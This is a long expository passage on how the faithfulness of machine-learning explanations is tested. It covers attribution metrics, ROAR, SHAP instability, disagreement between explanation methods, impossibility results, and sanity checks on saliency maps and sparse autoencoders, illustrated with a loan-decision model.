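Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody has the correct explanation to compare others with, which rules out the most obvious test of faithfulness. Anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need a method to estimate their importance.

People cannot use their own judgement to determine whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who marks the evidence for "dog" in a photograph will mark the dog, but the model may have relied on the grass. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human ratings and human-marked answers as tests of faithfulness. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, scores faithfulness separately from agreement with annotators, who marked the passages that support each answer.

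Without an answer key, researchers test for properties that they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanation.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too.
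- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

The loan model breaks the last assumption, because the effect of income depends on whether the applicant has arrears. An explanation can easily satisfy the assumption about similar inputs without being faithful. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is one that is the same for every input.

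Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail a strict test of faithfulness on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information about what it does. They wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and to establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to use.

### Three formulas

Most faithfulness metrics measure how the output changes when the input changes. In the formulas below, x is the input and s(x) is the model's support for the output being explained.

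Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity, which applies to feature attributions:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·δ − [s(x) − s(x − δ)] )² ]

Here φ is the list of attributions and δ is a change to the input. The term φ·δ multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. The second bracket is the actual change in the model's output, and E is the average over all the changes in the test. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error from using the attributions to predict the change in output, so a lower score is better.

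*ERASER* introduced two metrics for rationales. A rationale is a set R of features that an explanation lists as the reasons for a prediction, without scoring their importance.

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to support the output. A low value is good because it means the output loses little support when the rest of the input is removed. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the named features, so a high value is good.

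Suppose the lender gives arrears as the only reason for refusing the applicant with low income and arrears. Support for refusal is 1 minus the score, which is 0.9 for this applicant, and "removing" a fact means replacing it with the successful applicant's value. Both metrics can then range from 0 to 0.8. Keeping only the arrears lowers the support to 0.7, so sufficiency is a fairly good 0.2. Removing only the arrears also lowers the support to 0.7, so comprehensiveness is a poor 0.2. The arrears were enough for a refusal, but the lender would have refused without them. Whether the stated reason is faithful therefore depends on whether it was supposed to mean that the arrears were enough or that they were necessary.

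### A conflict on the loan model

The same problem arises when one formula is used to compare two explanations. For the refused applicant, local sensitivity gave 0.2 for each feature and the Shapley calculation gave 0.4. Each feature can change only by one full step, so these numbers can be used directly as forecasts of how much the score will rise.

| Change in the test | Actual rise in score | Sensitivity forecast | Squared error | Shapley forecast | Squared error |
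|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Both facts together | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only sensitivity is perfectly faithful when the test changes one feature at a time, and only Shapley is when the test changes both together. If a test mixes the two kinds of change, Shapley is more faithful whenever joint changes make up more than a fifth of the total. When the three possible changes are equally likely, the best attribution is one third for each feature, which neither method produces.

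Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when the test makes tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values have the lowest when it removes sets of features with a particular weighting. They recommended comparing attributions that describe slopes separately from attributions that divide up a total; otherwise, the choice of test can determine which method scores best.

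### What a test has to specify

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the tests rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The two versions of infidelity in the table meet this definition.

Shanklin and colleagues prove the same for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their example is a model that has four yes-or-no features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Three explanations assign different attributions to the features, and the rationale for each is its two highest-ranked features. They measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

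| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins one test. The model is not perverse, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

To show where such tests differ, Shanklin and colleagues break them into three parts. The comparisons are the changed inputs on which the test runs the model. The assessment rule determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The two tests on the loan model differ only in their comparisons.

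### How a bank chooses its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then applies Baseline Shapley, the method used earlier to divide up the refused applicant's shortfall, to split the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among these factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

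This procedure depends on the choice of reference applicant. The notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The official commentary on the US rules supports them, since one method it describes compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. With so strong a reference, a factor could look like a main reason for refusal even if the applicant did well enough on it to be approved.

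The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the log-odds of default, the scale the procedure uses, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

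Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is counted as contributing to it. The loan model has this form, because an applicant misses the 0.4 bonus if either fact is unfavourable. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports a particular kind of reference but does not settle how to treat interactions.

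### How far the metrics agree in practice

These examples show that metrics can conflict, but not how often. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from models that classify documents, label entries on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. The study applied 13 explanation methods to four models and eight datasets and scored the results with 17 metrics, most of them for faithfulness. It also computed Spearman correlations between the faithfulness metrics. A correlation of 1 means that two metrics produce the same ranking, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

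Five metrics, including a version of sufficiency, agreed strongly. Another, Sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with other metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest. Monotonicity scores an explanation 1 if the output rises at every step as features return to the input in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break this pattern, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity gave almost all methods nearly identical scores. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable.

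However, Sensitivity-N is a form of the infidelity measure. Both versions use the same squared error, but Sensitivity-N replaces random sets of features with reference values, while the version that failed added random noise to the input. Sensitivity-N therefore showed moderate agreement, and the other version none, because they changed the input in different ways.

The strong agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers calculated one of the five metrics directly from another, and all five replace features with the same reference values. Several explanation methods also make these replacements. Feature ablation, for example, scores a feature by replacing it and recording the change in the output, and one of the five metrics checks attributions against almost exactly that change. Feature ablation and occlusion, a similar method, predictably did far better than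 the other methods on that metric.

The methods that ranked highest for faithfulness also disagreed about the models. For one document classifier, Saifullah and colleagues measured what share of the top tenth of features came from the image of the page rather than its text or layout. The share was 83% using the network's attention weights, 59% using occlusion and 18% using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one.

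### Retraining after removing features

Metrics that remove features can also mislead because blanking out part of a photograph creates an image unlike any the model saw in training. The model may then fail because the image is strange, whether or not the missing part mattered. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a uniform value, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there even though the original network could not use it.

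Their remedy is RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, blanks out the top fraction, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three sets of photographs. The basic methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two ways of combining many noisy estimates, clearly did better than random.

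ROAR deals with unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model, so it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the lender's database holds two copies of the arrears record and the model uses only the first. A faithful explanation will identify the first copy. After ROAR removes it, the new model can learn to use the second copy and do just as well, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing more and more features until accuracy suddenly drops. That would show that there were several copies, but not which one the original model used.

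Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a different objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that blurring an attribution map without using the model cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, had the same weakness.

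The cause seems to be that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in. A solid gap can remove a whole feature, such as a bird's wing. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. The pixels were chosen without using the model in both cases, but the rectangle gets a much better ROAR score as an explanation because removing it lowers accuracy more.

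The blurring result is weaker evidence than the rectangles, because blurring may have made some maps more accurate, just as averaging noisy readings can improve an estimate without adding information. But Song and colleagues also construct a case in which ROAR is clearly wrong. An input has two random features, and the correct label always equals the first. One explanation names whichever feature the model relies on, while the other always names the first and so gives no information about the model. ROAR scores the uninformative explanation higher, because removing the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the label. It therefore rewards an explanation for identifying what predicts the label, when it should test whether the explanation identifies what the model uses.

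### Synthetic data with known answers

Another remedy is to create data from which features can be removed cleanly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does this, starting from an existing set of computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the shapes of these parts determine its class. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings resembles images the model was trained on. The true importance of the wings is how much removing them lowers the model's output. This measure is based on the model's own behaviour, so it is valid even if the model often misclassifies birds.

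Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace each outline, and a separate table of three numerical features. In the table, a feature's true importance is the change in output when its value drops by one small step. They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. These are some of the average overlaps with the true importances, where 1 is perfect:

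| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

No method did well on silhouettes or time series. Even though the correct answers were known, the ranking depended on how the researchers compared the methods' answers with them. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes, but it came first, with 0.932, on a measure of how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.510 on that measure, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

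Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that synthetic data may lack the complexity of real applications. A more basic objection is that their answer key assumes one of several competing definitions of importance, based on changing one component at a time. The gradient measures nearly the same thing as a one-step change in a table, which helps to explain its score of 0.980. For the loan model, this definition would make 0.2 the true importance of each fact and the Shapley values wrong, although they are correct answers to a different question.

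### Bad metrics or an incomplete requirement

One possible reason for this disagreement is that the metrics are bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote earlier research which found that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and some of the evidence clearly supports this. A metric is useless for comparing explanations if it gives nearly all of them a zero, or if it scores a random rectangle higher than random dots, whatever the explanations were meant to show.

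Shanklin and colleagues favour another reading, that the requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of attributions is not a definite claim, because it could be read as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking, or a selection of a few main reasons. Metrics that test different claims will disagree, and making each metric more precise will not resolve the disagreement.

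The loan model supports this reading. Its formula is public, its arithmetic is exact, and it has only four possible inputs, none of them strange, so bad measurement cannot explain why the two tests disagree. Both readings are therefore right about some of the disagreement. An auditor has to discard broken metrics and choose between sound ones according to what the explanation is for.

The second reading has limits. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Some people think a faithful explanation must also match the computation inside the model. For them, the dispute is about what faithfulness means as well as how to complete the requirement. An incomplete requirement also lets lenders pick whichever test their explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues want anyone who reports a faithfulness score to publish and justify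 the choices behind it.

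## Why one decision can have several conflicting explanations

Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decision. The earlier Shapley calculation compared the refused loan applicant with someone who had sufficient income and no arrears, and it attributed 0.4 each to income and arrears. If the lender instead picks a reference applicant who has sufficient income but is in arrears, that person scores 0.3, which is 0.2 more than the refused applicant. Only income differs between the two, so the calculation attributes the whole shortfall to income. If the reference applicant has no arrears but insufficient income, the shortfall is again 0.2, and the calculation attributes all of it to arrears.

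| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income's share | Arrears' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income, no arrears | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sufficient income, arrears | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Insufficient income, no arrears | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The model, the applicant and the method are the same in every row, so whoever chooses the reference input also chooses the stated reason. A lender could rule out the last two rows by requiring a reference applicant who got a loan. That requirement determines the reference here because only one kind of applicant gets a loan, but a real lender approves people with many different profiles, any of whom could be the reference.

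### The same method, run twice

SHAP software usually compares the case with a set of past cases, often a random sample, and averages each feature's share across those comparisons. If 70 of 100 sampled people have sufficient income and arrears, and the other 30 have insufficient income and no arrears, income accounts for 0.14 of the refused applicant's shortfall and arrears for 0.06. A sample with the opposite proportions would swap the two numbers. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between samples of 100, but when a model has many features of similar importance, a small difference can reorder them.

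Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give an example from German Credit, a standard dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants. A neural network predicted with high confidence that one applicant was a bad risk. SHAP listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. Another run on the same model and applicant listed savings, the checking account and credit history instead.

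Hwang and colleagues found that, across four datasets and five kinds of model, the top-ranked features often changed between runs, even when the model was confident. Some of this variation comes from the choice of reference set, but the software may add more by sampling the subsets of features. Larger samples help, and in earlier work they cite, results became more stable as the reference set grew from 100 to 1,000 cases. Summarising the data as a few typical cases also made the runs more alike, but it sometimes moved the results far from those obtained with the full data. They stress that SHAP results are defined relative to the reference set, so changing the set can make the results stable but also change what they measure.

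An explanation can also depend on how a lender records a fact. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing numbers such as age with broad bands. The decision changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP attribution changed materially in a large majority. In all six test conditions, SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it varied between reruns on unchanged inputs. LIME's did so in only two, so any apparent effect on LIME in the other four could have been noise.

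### The disagreement problem

Different methods also contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* through interviews, measurements and a user study. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, the order of those features, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

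Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Four compare the top features in two explanations. They measure the share of features that appear in both, and the share that also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare how the explanations rank any chosen set of features, using the correlation between the two rankings and the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order.

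The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed defendants using seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large segments, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle.

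In the user study, researchers showed 25 people five pairs of explanations, chosen because the two in each pair disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient times input, a simple gradient method, 7% of the time. Their reasons included the method's theory, how recent it was, whether the explanation matched their intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tables of data. None of these reasons shows that an explanation is right about the model, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

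The study's most striking figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, is based on only the 14 people who said they had met such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used other measures, such as fidelity. Even those two may have faced conflicting results, because tests of faithfulness also disagree with each other.

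More recent work on credit finds partial agreement between explanation methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The correlation between their rankings of the shared features was 0.43 and not statistically significant, though a test on only eight features could easily have missed a real relationship. *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP gave similar patterns for several features in German Credit, including loan length and amount. It treats such agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, but this is weaker evidence than three independent methods would give, because both versions of SHAP compute Shapley values.

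### Conflict without error

An interaction made the methods disagree on the loan model, though neither was wrong. Methods can also disagree about a model that only adds up its inputs. If a model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income, the gradient for income is the same for everyone. SHAP instead multiplies 0.01 by the gap, in thousands of pounds, between the applicant's income and the average, so an applicant with an average income gets zero. Both numbers are correct. This helps to explain why Krishna and colleagues also found disagreement about logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum.

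Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when two methods use the same reference input, treat absent features the same way and test the same kinds of change. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, so their results need not match. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) traces the disagreement to the methods' origins, since some come from game theory, some from approximating functions and some from trying to produce clear pictures.

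This defense of the methods doesn't justify treating them as interchangeable. It also doesn't apply when SHAP gives different answers on a rerun with the same settings. Even using a single, carefully specified method leaves some conflict. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP can rank features differently in models that make the same predictions.

### No better than guessing

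A user who settles on one method may still learn less from it than they think. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider two questions that people often use attributions to answer: whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds to that feature at all.

Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the adding-up property of Shapley values. If E[f(X)] is the average output on the reference data, it means that

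Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case being explained, and the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the case with quite different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but the two-feature loan model and models known to be linear do not.

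A score that depends only on income illustrates the proof. An applicant scores 0.1 and the average in the reference data is 0.5, so by completeness, income's attribution must be −0.4. Two models can both fit these numbers even if slightly more income would raise this applicant's score in one and lower it in the other, because the scores of people with quite different incomes can keep the average at 0.5. Both models give the same attribution, so nobody can tell from it whether a small rise in income would help.

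Now let a user apply any rule for turning attributions into answers. Let a be the rule's guaranteed rate of correct answers over all models in which more income helps, and b its guaranteed rate over all models in which it hurts. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

a + b ≤ 1

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a total above 1, which is also the total from tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "it helps" (1 + 0).

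This describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the correct answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The questions concerned small changes, which suits methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case, but people do use SHAP to answer such questions.

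Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model on changed inputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which the model responds to the features, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output cannot change too steeply. Running these tests is easy for a lender but usually impossible for an applicant.

### A definition of an informative explanation

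The impossibility result concerns particular questions and one family of methods. Günther and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's behaviour on other inputs. Let f be the model, x₀ the case being explained, and F the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. Then

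F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : expl(g, x₀) = expl(f, x₀) }

F_predict contains the models that are still possible once the recipient has seen the prediction, and F_explain those that remain once the recipient has also seen the explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other inputs. F|S stands for all the combinations of outputs that models in F can produce on that sample. The explanation is informative if, for every large enough sample size,

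Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

where ⊊ means "is part of, but smaller than". In words, there is some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone had left possible. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation would be perfectly faithful but would rule out nothing.

All three explanations of the loan refusal pass this test. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender records two yes-or-no facts, but thinks the four combinations of those facts could have any scores. Local sensitivity, used as a forecast for a full step, shows that either improvement alone would give 0.3, but not what both together would give. If the applicant knows that the reference is somebody with both facts in their favour, the Shapley values show that this person scores 0.9 and that the two single improvements lead to equal scores, but not what those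 scores are. The nearest counterfactual shows all four decisions but no scores.

This works because there are only four possible inputs. When income can be any amount, the model might behave one way at exactly this applicant's income and quite differently a penny away. Günther and colleagues prove the following results for several kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £20,000 and some arrears", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

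| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change only gradually |
| Counterfactual from a heuristic search | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit, or the output changes only gradually and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
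| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |

The proof for gradients changes the model only in a tiny region around the applicant, which can produce any slope there without changing the outputs on the sampled inputs. Limiting steepness alone does not help, because the slope could still change abruptly. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues calling gradients reliable for small enough changes, because without a limit on how fast the slope varies, nobody knows how small those changes must be.

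SHAP values depend on a much larger part of the model, but a tree of unlimited depth can match any finite sample and still produce any required SHAP values. This holds even for sums of single-feature trees, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution. If the contribution can jump anywhere, the contribution of a £20,100 income cannot be inferred from that of a £20,000 income.

Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for unrestricted trees: counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest, and anchors without exceptions. Both guarantee the same decision throughout a region, which a heuristic search for counterfactuals cannot do.

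Informativeness is a weak requirement. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and SHAP explanations of it count as informative although they may rule out very little. Günther and colleagues accept this and call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Real models and many explanations

In Günther and colleagues' framework, F represents what the recipient knows, so a limit on the model's complexity helps only if the developer discloses it. The negative results can therefore apply to deployed models, even though real trees have limited depth and training usually produces models more regular than the strange ones in the proofs. Günther and colleagues also show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose decision changes with a slight move away from a counterfactual, so a recipient who imagined a simple boundary would draw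 the wrong conclusion.

This reply is convincing for an applicant who knows nothing about the model, but less so for engineers, who may know a lot about how smooth their model is. Gradients and LIME did better on some tables, which suggests that trained models can be regular enough for some explanation methods to work. SHAP's poor results on the same networks show that regularity is not enough for every method. Günther and colleagues themselves think uninformative explanations can be useful for finding bugs or exploring data, where a wrong hint does little harm.

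Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap. Under that condition, even an auditor who collected thousands of explanations could not work out how the whole model behaves. Each explanation constrains only a tiny part of the model, and a rich enough class of models contains some that satisfy all the explanations and behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

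The proof, however, is about what an auditor can rule out with certainty. By that standard, a thousand correct predictions establish nothing about the next one either, yet people reasonably rely on tests because statistics can put a limit on the risk of error. A large collection of explanations might likewise support conclusions about what is probable. Günther and colleagues leave this possibility for future research, so their theorem does not show that such collections are useless.

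### Averaging and combining explanations

When explanation methods disagree, a natural response is to combine them. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the feature rankings from three methods and penalises features when the methods disagree about the direction of their effect. In *WISCA*, Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) put all attributions on a common scale and give less weight to cases in which the model was unsure. They tested this on six synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew, and the combined result consistently matched the most reliable single method. This is useful when nobody knows which method that is. But the relevant features were those that determine the correct label, and a trained model may rely on others.

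*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) shows why averaging can help. For squared error, the rule is

error of the average = average error − diversity

where diversity measures how far the separate explanations lie from their average. On the loan model, averaging local sensitivity with the Shapley values gives 0.3 for each feature. In the earlier test of forecasts, this has a squared error of 0.01 for one improvement and 0.04 for both together. The average is better than picking a method at random, but on each question it is worse than the method designed to answer it, which makes no error.

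Averaging therefore works best when explanations differ because of random noise. Averaging several SHAP runs that use random reference sets is much like using one larger set, and the result approaches a definite value. Averaging over different reference applicants also has a clear meaning, since it compares the applicant with a mixed group, though somebody still has to choose the mix. When the methods measure different things, the average may not be a meaningful measure of any of them.

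*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This may produce a model that is easier to explain, but agreement that the developer has trained for is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

It can be useful to keep conflicting explanations. Suppose a lender would approve an applicant with either a higher income or no arrears. Averaging the two explanations could suggest making half of each improvement, which might achieve nothing, so the applicant needs to hear about both options. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that no single attribution method can, in general, always point to a change that would help and also stay stable when the input changes slightly. Returning a set of attributions is one way around this, and would also make it harder for a lender to show only the explanation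 that suits it.

Averaging explanations adds no information, so it cannot make uninformative explanations informative. To make them informative, Günther and colleagues want developers to add either a stated limit on the model's complexity or a guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

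## Testing explanations of neural networks and language models

Unlike the two-feature loan model, a language model with billions of parameters is too large for anyone to check an explanation against the complete model. But researchers can run the model on any input, change any part of it, and make as many altered copies as they like, which scientists who study brains or economies cannot do with their subjects.

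Even with this access, it is easier to show that an explanation is worthless than to show that it is right. One simple check is to run the explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still returns a convincing explanation, its convincing explanations of trained networks are poor evidence of what those networks learned.

### Saliency maps from random networks

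In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this check to feature attributions for images, which mark the pixels that mattered. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the false labels, and compared the maps with those from normal training.

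Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions were scrambled almost at once, but its map of a bird still looked like a bird after many layers had been randomized, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the problem.

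The result of a sanity check also depends on the test images. If an image contains one object and that object determines the label, a faithful saliency map looks similar to an outline of the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing is weak evidence that a method is correct. A method that computed every attribution correctly and then reversed its sign would pass, because its output would still change with the model's weights.

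### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a long list of mostly inactive entries, raise the same worry. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each entry from the passages that activated it, then used that description to predict which tokens would activate it. In the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

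A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an easily described entry, such as one that responds to "overdue", can exist without any learning. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models than in the random ones, where they mostly responded to one word or a few.

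Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 patterns from a known set of 3,200. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the patterns, and the best recovered 43%. All four still reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variance, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the right patterns.

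The next tests, on real language models, used autoencoders that were partly random. One version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe the entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. But this version was only loosely random, because training could move each entry's direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to nearly any useful one. Versions with completely fixed directions did worse on editing, at about 0.6, but matched ordinary autoencoders at finding one entry that detects a given concept. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will fit by luck, so the concept test is weak evidence of learning. The editing test is still somewhat informative.

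### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested so many places that some matched by chance, and their analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Many correlations were nominally significant, but a routine correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This result is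 harder to dismiss because it may be genuine, since even random layers produce different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible".

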